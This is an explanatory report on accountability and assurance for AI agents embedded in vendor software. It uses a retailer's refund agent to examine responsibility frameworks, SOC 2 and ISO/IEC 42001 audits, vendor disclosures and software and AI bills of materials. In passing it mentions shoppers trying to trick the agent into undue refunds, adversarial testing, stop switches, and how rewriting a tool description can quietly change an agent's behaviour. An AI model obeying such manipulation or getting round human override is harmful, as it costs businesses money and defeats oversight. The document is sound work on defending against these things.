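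### An owner for the whole agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists specific safeguards, or controls, in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) and divides responsibility for each one among five roles. The vendor of an embedded agent is an "application provider" and its customer is an "AI customer". The other roles are the model provider, the cloud provider and the "orchestrated service provider", which runs the platform between models and applications. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It includes all of the alliance's older matrix for cloud services, so a customer that already uses the older matrix can build on that work.

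The Cloud Security Alliance designed that matrix for AI services in general. On 22 June 2026 it published a version for agents, *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). According to the paper, agents need their own version because they operate autonomously, pass work to other agents, keep memories between tasks and use tools that belong to other organisations. The model maps the five roles onto ten layers, from infrastructure up to governance and accountability. The layers come from a companion paper, the alliance's *AI Agents* (2026).

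It also introduces an "Agent Owner", which has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. If the refund agent asks another agent to judge a photograph of a broken vase and that agent gets it wrong, the refund agent's owner is still accountable for the refund. Under the Coalition for Secure AI framework, by contrast, accountability for behaviour moves between companies as the agent becomes more autonomous.

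The coalition's scheme assigns an accountable party to each component but not to the combination. The vendor's prompt, the retailer's policy and the model can each be defensible but together produce refunds for deliveries that weren't late. No layer's controls have clearly failed in that case, but a single Agent Owner would still have to deal with the problem.

For an embedded agent, however, either the retailer or the vendor could plausibly be the Agent Owner. The retailer set the refund policy, pays the refunds and has its name on the website. The vendor designed the agent, switched it on and runs it. As owner, the retailer would have to answer for a model and a prompt that it can't change, while the vendor would have to answer for refund policies written by thousands of customers. A customer should ask the vendor which of them is the Agent Owner, and get an answer before an incident. It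 shouldn't confuse that role with the owner listed in its own inventory, because the head of customer service may manage the agent day to day without the company having accepted accountability for the vendor's work.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that model providers should be able to constrain what models can do, but that the final decision on a high-impact action should belong to the customer organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences. A provider knows its model best, but it may not know the customer's contracts, local regulations or approval rules. The paper also promotes a particular system for governing agents, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

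The argument works best for a company that runs its own agent and can insert an approval step. The retailer bears the consequences of its refund agent's actions, but it has the final say only if the vendor lets it hold a refund before the money is sent. Following Wang's principle would therefore require vendors to build that step.

### The retailer's table

The table below applies the coalition's assignments to the refund agent and checks whether the party named can change the thing it answers for.

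| Part of the agent | Accountable party | Can that party change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Yes. The vendor can also switch to another model. |
| System prompt | Vendor | Yes, except for any instructions the retailer adds. |
| Refund tool | Vendor | Yes. |
| Refund limit | Retailer, because it is a business rule | Only if the vendor offers a setting for it. |
| Customer data | Retailer | Partly. It chooses what to store on the platform, but the vendor largely determines what the agent can read. |
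| Logs | Retailer, for monitoring the agent and deciding how long to keep records | Only for events that the vendor records and shows it. |
| Shutdown | Retailer, for the policy on when to stop the agent | Only if the vendor has built a switch that the retailer can use. |

The model developer and the vendor can change nearly everything in their rows, but the retailer needs the vendor's help to fully control any of its four rows.

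The refund limit is the clearest case, and it helps to split its row between the vendor and the retailer. The vendor answers for providing a working control, and the retailer answers for the number it enters, since how much to refund is a business decision. If the vendor provides no control, the retailer can only decide whether to use the agent at all, so the vendor should also answer for the $200 limit it chose. With a control, the retailer could lower the limit to $100, which would cut the most the agent could pay out in a month from $1 million to $500,000.

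Responsibility for shutdown is divided in the same way. The Coalition for Secure AI calls immediate human intervention a critical requirement for all autonomous agents. It makes the developer responsible for building the mechanism and the customer accountable for the related policy and training. The retailer might decide, for example, that any shift supervisor can stop the agent when refunds reach $20,000 in a day. Supervisors can't carry out that policy if only the vendor's support desk, which closes at six, can switch the agent off.

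The coalition wants developers and platforms to log each tool the agent calls, the details of the call, any human override and any attempt to cross a boundary. Organisations then monitor how the agent uses its tools. A retailer, for example, can't monitor the agent's calls unless the vendor has logged them.

The coalition also makes the customer accountable for what users type into a finished application. That is reasonable for an office suite, where the users are employees and the company can train them. The refund agent's users are shoppers, and some will try to talk it into refunds they aren't due, which the retailer can't prevent through training. The vendor is better placed to filter such messages and to refuse refunds that don't match the order, so the retailer should ask it to accept this responsibility.

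### The case for the tables and the case against

Without an agreed division, each company tends to define its own part narrowly. The Security Boulevard article says that when its author's security company reported flaws in several AI tools, almost all the vendors replied that the problem wasn't theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, user error and browser weaknesses as out of scope. A security company benefits from publicising such replies, but they are what one would expect when nobody has agreed where the vendors' duties end.

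A table can also expose a gap before it causes harm. The retailer could send the seven rows above to its vendor and ask for a name and a setting in each. If the cell for the refund limit came back empty, the retailer would know about that gap from the first day. But the coalition's playbook allows 30 days for assessment and 90 for implementation, while the notices in the previous section gave customers between 15 and 30 days, so the retailer would need its table ready before the vendor announced the agent.

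Some analysts doubt that the cloud model is the right starting point. SiliconANGLE argued in September 2026 that the cloud model divides responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. It called for a model of accountability for decisions and outcomes. This criticism applies strongly to the coalition's layers but less to the Agent Owner, who is accountable for an agent's actions wherever in the chain the fault began.

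Another objection is that companies help write the tables that allocate their own duties. The Coalition for Secure AI names Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors to its framework. ServiceNow sells embedded agents, and Anthropic develops models that drive other companies' agents. These companies know how the systems work, so the tables would probably be worse without them. The framework also doesn't simply favour them, since it moves accountability towards developers and agent providers as agents become more autonomous. But it assigns customers most of the duties that depend on a vendor's cooperation, and a group of customers might well have drafted that part differently.

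The tables are also not binding. OASIS publishes the Coalition for Secure AI's framework outside its standards track, and the coalition leaves consequences to regulation, contracts and governance policy. A vendor can endorse every row and still refuse to pay when its prompt causes a loss. Legal duties also override any written agreement between the two companies. The framework lists the evidence each party should be able to produce, which a customer can check.

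Zeltser, writing about security for online software, offers a history suggesting that regulation and liability shift duties. American rules in 1979 and British rules in 2024 made banks bear more of their customers' fraud losses, and the banks then paid for stronger defences. Regulation and liability remained the constant pressure across four rounds of new security measures. Zeltser expects the same for AI agents once courts and regulators decide who pays when a compromised agent takes an action that looks intentional. American Express acted before those decisions, making a liability commitment in April 2026 that covers purchases started by agents.

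## Checking the vendor through questionnaires, certificates and audits

A vendor that has accepted its share of the duties may still neglect them, so the customer needs evidence that it is carrying them out. Most large companies already gather some through vendor risk management, the checks a customer makes on a supplier before purchase and during the contract. A customer can learn from these checks whether the vendor runs a secure and orderly business, but it learns much less about whether the agent makes good decisions. The agent may also have changed by the time anyone reads the results.

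### The review cycle

A customer first ranks its suppliers by how much damage each could do. It sends the riskier ones a questionnaire and reads their certificates and audit reports. Then it approves each supplier, rejects it or asks for improvements. It repeats the review at set intervals, often every year for the most important suppliers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor checks whether a company reviews AI services according to how critical they are, and how it assesses its providers.

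An embedded agent can make the ranking outdated. The retailer probably ranked its help desk by the subscription price and the personal data on the platform. Neither changed when the vendor added the refund agent, but the platform can now spend the retailer's money. The ranking should also reflect what the software can do without approval.

Vendors fill out questionnaires about themselves, and customers rarely verify the answers. Many customers use a standard set of questions, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ or the SIG from the industry group Shared Assessments, so that the vendor doesn't have to answer a different set for each customer. These standard sets are good for finding missing basics, such as encryption or a plan for data breaches.

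Yes-or-no questions about AI are easy for a vendor to answer favorably. It can truthfully say that it has a responsible-AI policy even if its agent rejects one in ten valid refund requests. The retailer would learn more by asking for a test result or a demonstration.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, the procedures and technical safeguards that keep the service running as promised. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules. People often call the report a certification, but the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that it is not one. The auditor's opinion can include reservations.

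A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covers a platform it runs as of 1 August 2025. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months and lists the tests and any failures, so a customer should normally ask for Type 2.

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the vendor chooses which others to include. Processing integrity is the most relevant to the refund agent's work, because it concerns whether a system processes things completely, accurately and with proper authority. Vendors often leave it out. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI-based contract software, had its auditor cover security, availability and confidentiality. Salesforce's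 *SOC 2 Report* for Agentforce and its Einstein AI platform covers the same three.

Including processing integrity would help only partly, because the auditor measures the controls against the vendor's own promises. In ContractPodAI's report, the controls have to give reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". If the help-desk vendor never promised that its agent would judge refunds correctly, the auditor has no such promise to test. *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the audit firm LBMC, goes further, arguing that outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI but not on its output.

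Those controls still matter to the retailer. *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026), from the audit firm Schellman, explains that the firm's auditors would examine an AI application much as they examine other systems, looking at access, data handling and configuration. Such an audit could reveal that a former vendor employee could still edit the refund agent's system prompt. The auditors had no authoritative AICPA guidance on AI to follow at that time. The AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page lists a proposed update to the SOC 2 criteria, dated 28 October 2026, and KPMG expects the changes to cover AI.

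The retailer also has to check the report's product and dates. Salesforce has a separate report for Agentforce Operations, so a customer could easily read the wrong one. The listing for that *SOC 2 Report* gives its period as 1 February to 30 June 2026, but its last update as 9 June, three weeks before the period ended. One of the dates may be a typing error, but a customer relying on the report should ask.

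The vendor may exclude from its SOC 2 report the controls of companies it depends on, such as the model developer, in which case the auditor has not tested those controls. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. If the retailer doesn't operate them, it can't rely on the auditor's conclusion.

### Who pays the auditor

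The vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Professional rules require the auditor to be independent, and an accountant who breaks them can lose their licence. But the vendor wants a clean report quickly, and it can hire a different auditor next year.

Accountants warn in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that the push for cheap, high-volume reports may reduce quality and objectivity. Much of the pressure comes from companies that sell software for preparing SOC reports and also work with the auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* advises auditors to examine any arrangement that limits their ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

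The AICPA has increased its scrutiny of firms that do SOC 2 work. Audit firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine their work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned, from 1 June 2026, to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. After allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warned companies against treating a SOC 2 report as a formality. A customer can judge the report's scope, the rigour of the tests and the findings for itself, as KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises. KPMG sells such audits, but following its advice takes only a few hours of reading.

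### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body, paid by the organisation, checks that the organisation has an AI policy and named responsibilities, assesses the risks and the effects on people, audits itself, and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

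The vendor also proposes the scope, which may be the whole company or one product line. The retailer should ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the vendor uses and explains why it left others out.

Unlike a SOC 2 report, the certificate is specifically about AI, but it covers how the vendor manages AI. If the vendor assessed its refund agent, found that it decided 2% of requests wrongly, and documented its decision to accept that rate, it could well keep its certificate. The retailer would have 100 wrong decisions a month, at an error rate it might never have accepted itself.

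### What vendors publish about their agents

A customer might look for evidence about the agents themselves in what vendors publish. Staufer and colleagues searched for such information on 30 agents, 13 of them enterprise products, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They checked eight safety items for each agent, such as safeguards, internal test results and outside testing, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

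Enterprise agents had the largest gaps:

| Kind of agent | Safety fields | Fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (13 agents) | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser (5 agents) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat (12 agents) | 96 | 42 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that develop their own models, and none is a customer-service or HR product. The researchers could document outside testing for only three agents, all from Anthropic or OpenAI.

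Compliance documents were much easier to find. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented standard such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Enterprise vendors treated safety mainly as compliance and data security, so a customer could collect several certificates and still have no test results for the agent itself.

HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses set up agents from templates, was typical. It had SOC 2 and other compliance documents and had commissioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but it published neither the test's method nor its results. An agent's actions need approval by default, but users can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can work without approval. The researchers found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent while it was running.

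They describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use its agent, and those customers can't inspect the model. Evaluating the model alone may therefore falsely reassure buyers, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and on how independently it works. Even a thorough safety report on the refund agent's model wouldn't show the retailer whether the vendor's prompt makes the agent too generous.

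An empty field means the researchers found no public information. The vendor may have tested its agent but kept the results private, or may share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They also excluded agents built for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot. Some products have surely changed since the cut-off. The figures are good evidence that customers must ask for test results, but weaker evidence of how safe the agents are.

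### Questions for the refund agent

The Coalition for Secure AI framework lists the evidence a buyer can request for each layer. SOC 2 reports appear under the platform that runs the model. For the application layer, which includes the refund agent's tools and checks, the framework lists design documents, safety tests, tests of human override and records of what the agent did. The coalition expects sellers of finished AI applications to provide every kind of evidence that applies to the technology they use.

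The coalition also asks for more evidence as an agent becomes more independent. At L3, where employees watch the agent work, it wants proof that the guardrails hold and a quarterly test of the override. At L4, where employees handle only exceptions, it adds complete logs of the agent's actions, regular reviews of its permissions, and tests of the stop switch every month or after each deployment. The refund agent is at one of these two levels, so the retailer could send its vendor questions like these:

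| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the agent use, and how do you announce changes? | The current version, and the notice customers received for the last change |
| What can the agent do without approval? | A full list of its permissions, and a demonstration that it refuses to pay $201 |
| How often does it wrongly pay or wrongly refuse a refund? | Results of tests on the whole agent, with the date, version and number of cases |
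| What happens when a shopper tries to trick it? | A report from people who attacked the agent, and proof of the repairs |
| Who can stop it, and how quickly? | The dated result of the last stop-switch test |
| Can a shopper reach a person? | A test conversation that ends with a member of staff |
| What record does it leave? | The complete log of one refund |
| Do your audit reports cover this agent and the model developer? | The pages that give the scope, the period and any excluded companies |

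The number of test cases matters in the third answer. If the agent made no mistakes in 100 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For the retailer, that would be 150 wrong decisions a month, involving $12,000 at the average refund. To bring the upper end down to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 tests without an error. The result applies only if the test cases resemble real requests from the retailer's shoppers.

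Some vendors will have no answer to several of these questions. The retailer can still use the agent, but a member of staff should approve the refunds until the vendor provides the evidence or the retailer gathers enough of its own.

### A yearly review of a product that changes weekly

If a vendor changes its product every week, a customer that reviews it once a year sees one version in 52. If the vendor added the refund agent the day after a review, the agent could pay out up to $4.8 million before the next review, assuming refunds of average size.

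Audit reports also add a delay. Salesforce's reports on Agentforce cover overlapping five-month periods, and judging by the dates on its website, each comes out about six weeks after its period ends. A customer who looked on 13 July 2026, the day before the newest report came out, would have found evidence only up to 31 January. With a vendor that publishes one report a year, the evidence can be even older.

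Because a SOC 2 auditor tests how the vendor approves changes, an old report still gives some assurance about later changes if the vendor keeps to the same procedure. But the procedure may only require a second engineer to approve a new system prompt, and an approved prompt could still make the agent refund every late delivery twice.

The retailer therefore needs to review the product when something important changes, as well as on a fixed date:

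| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new agent, or less supervision of an existing one | The supplier's ranking and all the questions above |
| A new model or system prompt | Test results for the new version |
| A new tool or permission, or a higher refund limit | The list of permissions, the largest possible loss and the stop switch |
| A new subprocessor | Where data goes, and whether any audit report covers the new company |
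| A security incident or serious fault at the vendor or model developer | The cause, the repair and whether it affected the retailer |
| An expired certificate, or an auditor's reservation about the controls | What the vendor is doing to fix the problem |
| A new refund policy or much higher volume at the retailer | Whether the old tests still match how the retailer uses the agent |

Repeating the whole review every time the vendor changes something would be impractical. GitHub retired 20 models in eleven weeks, which would have kept a review team busy the whole time. A reviewer can often recheck only the affected answers in an afternoon. This depends on the vendor announcing its changes, and vendors may rewrite a system prompt without telling anyone.

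In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, called for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual compliance checks. He blamed competition between software companies for rushed features and weak security. He reported that the bank's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents in three years, and that the bank had cut off some compromised suppliers.

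His main concern was security, especially online services that connect directly to a company's internal systems. In his example, an attacker could read confidential messages through an AI calendar tool with access to corporate email. He also named AI agents among the services that amplify these risks and spread them quickly. Continuous evidence could also be used to check whether refunds are correct, which evidence of secure connections wouldn't show. The vendor could rerun a fixed set of test requests after every update and publish the results to its customers.

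A software provider's reply in TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience* called the warning "no great surprise", since criminals had turned to suppliers as large businesses strengthened their own defences. MongoDB, a database company, responded by working with the Cloud Security Alliance and the security firm GuidePoint on a list of 41 security controls that online software should offer its customers. MSSP Alert's *New CSA Framework Aims to Close Gaps in SaaS Security* describes the controls, which cover areas such as logging, user access and change management. In the same article, Jonathan Villa of GuidePoint argued that SOC 2 and ISO reviews concentrate on the vendor's organisation, when customers need to know what a specific product lets them configure.

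Villa's criticism is a little hard on SOC 2, since the auditor examines a particular system. But a customer can read through a hundred pages of an audit report without learning whether the product has a setting it needs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF)* now includes a standard questionnaire, which the retailer could use to ask about logs and administrator controls. In *Standardizing the SaaS Ecosystem*, De Haan (2026) argued that AI agents have made such a standard more necessary. The questionnaire doesn't provide the continuous evidence that Opet wanted, because a vendor's answers go out of date, as with any questionnaire.

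### Who should do the auditing

Each customer could do its own audit of the agent. The retailer knows its refund policy and loses money when the agent overpays, so it has the knowledge and motive to check those payments. But it lacks access to the software. Developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary AI software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. JPMorgan Chase may be able to insist on access, but a retailer paying $240,000 a year probably can't, even if its contract includes a right to audit. Separate audits also waste effort. If 1,000 customers each spent 40 hours auditing the same agent, they would spend 40,000 hours in total, and most would never see its system prompt.

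An independent auditor could examine the agent once for all its customers. The most developed scheme is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which updates it every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for the standard, describes an audit in which the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and the finance-software company BlackLine announced its certification in November (Bramwell, 2026).

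In October, AIUC and the AICPA, an accountancy body, announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

Testing the agent itself fills the biggest gap that SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave. But Sensiba and Schellman sell these audits, so their accounts of the standard are partly advertising. Adversarial prompts mainly show how an agent handles people trying to trick it. The retailer would also want results for ordinary requests, and it would want error rates because a certificate records only that the agent passed. A shared auditor also can't test the agent with every customer's refund policy.

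A shared auditor paid by the vendor has the same conflict of interest as a SOC 2 auditor. Customers could reduce it by choosing the auditor together, for instance through a trade association, and having the vendor pay a fixed fee. The vendor then couldn't choose a lenient auditor.

A public regulator could compel access and wouldn't depend on the vendor for income. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require structured disclosure. But a regulator would struggle to test thousands of products that change every week, and it would reasonably put hiring and medicine ahead of $80 refunds. It could oversee more products by setting minimum tests and inspecting the auditors who run them.

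A shared auditor is the best choice for checking the parts of the refund agent that are the same for every retailer, such as the vendor's prompt and tools, while each retailer has to check its own policy and settings. Checking for wrongly refused refunds is harder to leave to the auditor or the retailer, because the shopper bears the loss first and the vendor hears mostly from retailers. An auditor working for the vendor and the retailer may therefore look harder for overpayments than for wrongful refusals. A public body would have the strongest reason to require vendors to test for both errors and publish the results.

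## Software ingredient lists and what they show about agents

An audit report may describe a version of the product that the vendor has since replaced. The usual list of a product's components, the machine-readable software bill of materials (SBOM), can be more current because the vendor can generate a new one automatically with every release. Customers use SBOMs mainly to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. They learn much less about an agent from an SBOM, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and permissions as well as its code.

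### What an SBOM contains

Programmers assemble most software from existing components, many of them free, and those components contain others. A software bill of materials (SBOM) records them all as a nested list. Each entry gives the component's name, version, producer and licence, the components it depends on, and an identifier that a program can look up in databases of known flaws. Each entry also has a hash, a short string calculated from the component's file, which changes if anyone alters the file. SPDX and CycloneDX are two widely used SBOM formats.

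In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Many vendors had built Log4j into their products, and customers often couldn't tell which ones. In Delinea's *The Importance of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) with Allan Friedman*, Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, argued that organisations respond far more efficiently when they know what software they have.

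A company with SBOMs could have searched them for the affected versions. If the retailer had found Log4j in its help desk, it would have asked the vendor whether an attacker could exploit the flaw there, since a product may contain a faulty component without using the faulty part. Vendors can answer in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). The retailer couldn't have repaired the vendor's servers, but it could have pressed for a repair date or suspended its use of the platform. If a complete SBOM had no entry for Log4j, the retailer could have gone on to check the next product it used.

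### The 2021 minimum and the 2026 update

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, formalised the software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2018 (Safronov, McCaigue et al., *TAIBOM*, 2025). In July 2021 the NTIA published minimum elements for an SBOM, with seven data fields covering each component's supplier, name, version, identifiers and dependencies, and the list's author and date.

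The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies replaced that document on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds ten fields, including the hash, the licence and a digital signature from whoever made the list. The 2021 version covered only the components a product uses directly, while the update covers every component, however deeply nested. Vendors should also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The update creates no new legal requirements.

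The agencies' guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) also covers online software and AI, but does not specify which extra fields these may need. Vendors should issue a new SBOM with every version or update. If the help-desk vendor updates its platform weekly, the retailer would receive 52 SBOMs a year, and a company with 100 such products would receive 5,200. CISA acknowledges that this volume may overwhelm vendors and customers, and suggests customers' programs could fetch snapshots automatically. It also warns that some uses of SBOMs may not work for online software, because producers and operators share responsibility for security.

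Under the 2026 guidance, vendors may leave files that aren't code out of the ingredient list, and configuration files are optional. This matters more for agents, because a system prompt is text and the vendor may keep the refund limit in a configuration file or a database. A vendor could therefore follow the guidance fully and still leave out the prompt and the limit.

### Are SBOMs worth the trouble?

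The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) describes earlier federal software-security rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Supporters of SBOMs answer that searching for components by hand also takes a lot of work. A Tech Transforms summary of a podcast with Friedman quotes an estimate that SBOMs across one company's products would save it thousands of hours a year. Once a vendor's build tools generate an SBOM automatically, most of the remaining work probably falls on the customers who have to interpret it.

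The lists aren't always accurate. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SBOM generators often produced different results for the same software. CISA, however, states that tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data. A signature proves who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a vendor can sign an incomplete list. A customer can scan software installed on its own machines for unlisted components, but the retailer can't do this with a help desk that runs on the vendor's servers.

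AI coding tools may make it harder to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) accurate. Trent (2026) argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that coding assistants routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional SBOM. For example, an assistant might copy a function from a free library instead of importing the library, and an SBOM generator that looks only for imports would miss the copied code.

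Some vendors worry that an SBOM could help attackers find weaknesses in their software. Friedman replied that vendors can share SBOMs privately, that skilled attackers can analyse the software without one, and that automated attacks don't use them. His argument is persuasive for a single product, but a database that combines SBOMs for thousands of products is a more attractive target, because an attacker could search it for a weakness that many organisations share.

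Even an accurate list doesn't help a customer who has an old version or can't interpret it. SecurityWeek's *Are SBOMs Failing?* reports that vendors don't always send customers a new SBOM after an update, so a customer who doesn't ask may not know the list has changed. The independent researcher Devashri Datta told the magazine that companies have plenty of data but struggle to turn it into decisions they can defend. She also said that companies hesitate to issue VEX statements, often because they fear liability if the statements are wrong.

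SBOMs help customers respond to an attack but do little to stop one from starting. SecurityWeek's conclusion that SBOMs and VEX have failed is therefore too strong, because it rests on attacks through suppliers having become more frequent since the two were introduced. A fairer test would compare how quickly companies with and without SBOMs repair the same flaw.

### What the law requires

US federal agencies may require SBOMs from their suppliers but generally don't have to. On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded a memorandum that had required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now sets requirements according to its own risks. An agency can require the producer by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, OMB says agencies should ask in the contract for an SBOM of the "runtime production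 environment", meaning the software running on the vendor's servers. Private customers could usefully ask for the same, because an SBOM made from the source code may not match what the vendor is running.

President Trump has ordered the Department of War to make defence contractors submit a bill of materials covering software as well as physical parts, traced back to raw materials, according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Orders Defense Contractors to Map Software, Suppliers Across Critical Supply Chains*. The department has 180 days to write the policies and another 90 days to issue the regulations. The requirement could apply to cloud providers several levels below the main contractor in the supply chain.

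The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. This requirement and most others apply only from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

The Act may not help the retailer much. It covers online services mainly where a product needs them to work, so a help desk that runs only in a browser may fall outside it. Technical documentation is also meant for regulators, and the duty to prepare an SBOM doesn't by itself entitle a customer to a copy, so a customer that wants one will usually have to ask for it in the contract.

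### The G7's SBOM for AI

CISA argued as early as 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data behind them, because AI is software, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which includes CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other six countries, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". They are voluntary, and they add to the ordinary SBOM. The group sorted 50 fields into seven clusters:

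| Cluster | Fields | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including who made it, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its version, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, training and known weaknesses |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of the data |
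| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and measures such as uptime and speed |

A customer should be able to notice a new model from the fields for its name, version and date. The system's own date should change too, since the group counts a new model as a system update. The model's hash would be the best evidence, because it would change even if the developer replaced the model under the same version number. But the help-desk vendor uses another firm's model over the internet and doesn't have the file, so it can only enter "unknown" unless the model developer supplies the hash.

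A new tool could appear among the system's components, in the description of its data flows, or under infrastructure, where the G7 group's examples include "tools used by the AI system". If the vendor connected the refund agent to a delivery company, a careful list would show it. A customer could more easily miss a change in what the agent can do with an existing tool, because an entry for "order database" would look the same after the agent gained the ability to change delivery addresses.

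None of the 50 fields is for the system prompt. A vendor could list the prompt as a component and might raise the system's version number after rewriting the prompt, but the customer would learn only that something had changed. The list also has no field for a spending limit or for which actions need approval.

The group considered adding a field for how independently the AI system makes decisions. It recognised that this could help customers judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently. A customer with an embedded agent would probably find the missing field more useful than most of the 50 fields included, though it is understandable that security agencies from seven countries would first agree on a list of parts.

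### Formats for AI and for agents

An AI-BOM is a bill of materials that covers models, datasets and other AI components. The G7's fields are one version, and SPDX and CycloneDX also have extensions for AI. Safronov and colleagues found that these extensions don't securely link a trained model to the data and code that produced it, so a customer can't check for tampering. They similarly criticise model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models, because developers write the cards themselves and nothing forces anyone to check them. Their format, TAIBOM, adds signatures and hashes at each stage.

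Another approach is to generate the AI-BOM from the running system. Radanliev and colleagues built software that records the model and its components during a job and checks them against databases of known flaws. They tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated secure research environment. Of the matches it made between components and known flaws, 96.2% were correct. Automatic records are less likely than handwritten ones to omit something by accident. But the software has to run where the model runs, so only the vendor could use it on the refund agent.

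Several proposals from 2026 would also record what an agent can do. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds system prompts, tool servers and permissions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes a list for the MCP servers that link agents to outside tools, covering each tool's description, its riskiest inputs and any approval step. The descriptions matter because an agent chooses its tools partly by reading them, so a vendor could change the agent's behaviour by rewriting one, without installing anything new.

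*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines the list of an agent's capabilities with a record of its actions, so an investigator could trace a bad action back to its source and forward to anything else it affected. *AgentFlow* (2026) automatically analyzes source code to determine which agents can call which tools and which safeguards apply. This analysis doesn't depend on anyone's description of the agent, but customers who buy software with an embedded agent rarely have the source code.

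No standards body has adopted any of these agent formats. A vendor could reasonably refuse to fill in a different one for each customer, so it makes more sense for a customer to require certain fields than a particular format.

### What AgentRiskBOM found

Of the proposals, *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), published in June, offers the most direct comparison to existing lists. Its format adds to an SBOM or AI-BOM by recording an agent's tools, permissions, level of autonomy and memory, along with which actions need approval, which passwords and keys it can use, and what it logs. The vendor can supply a hash of the system prompt instead of the text, so a customer can see that the prompt has changed without reading it.

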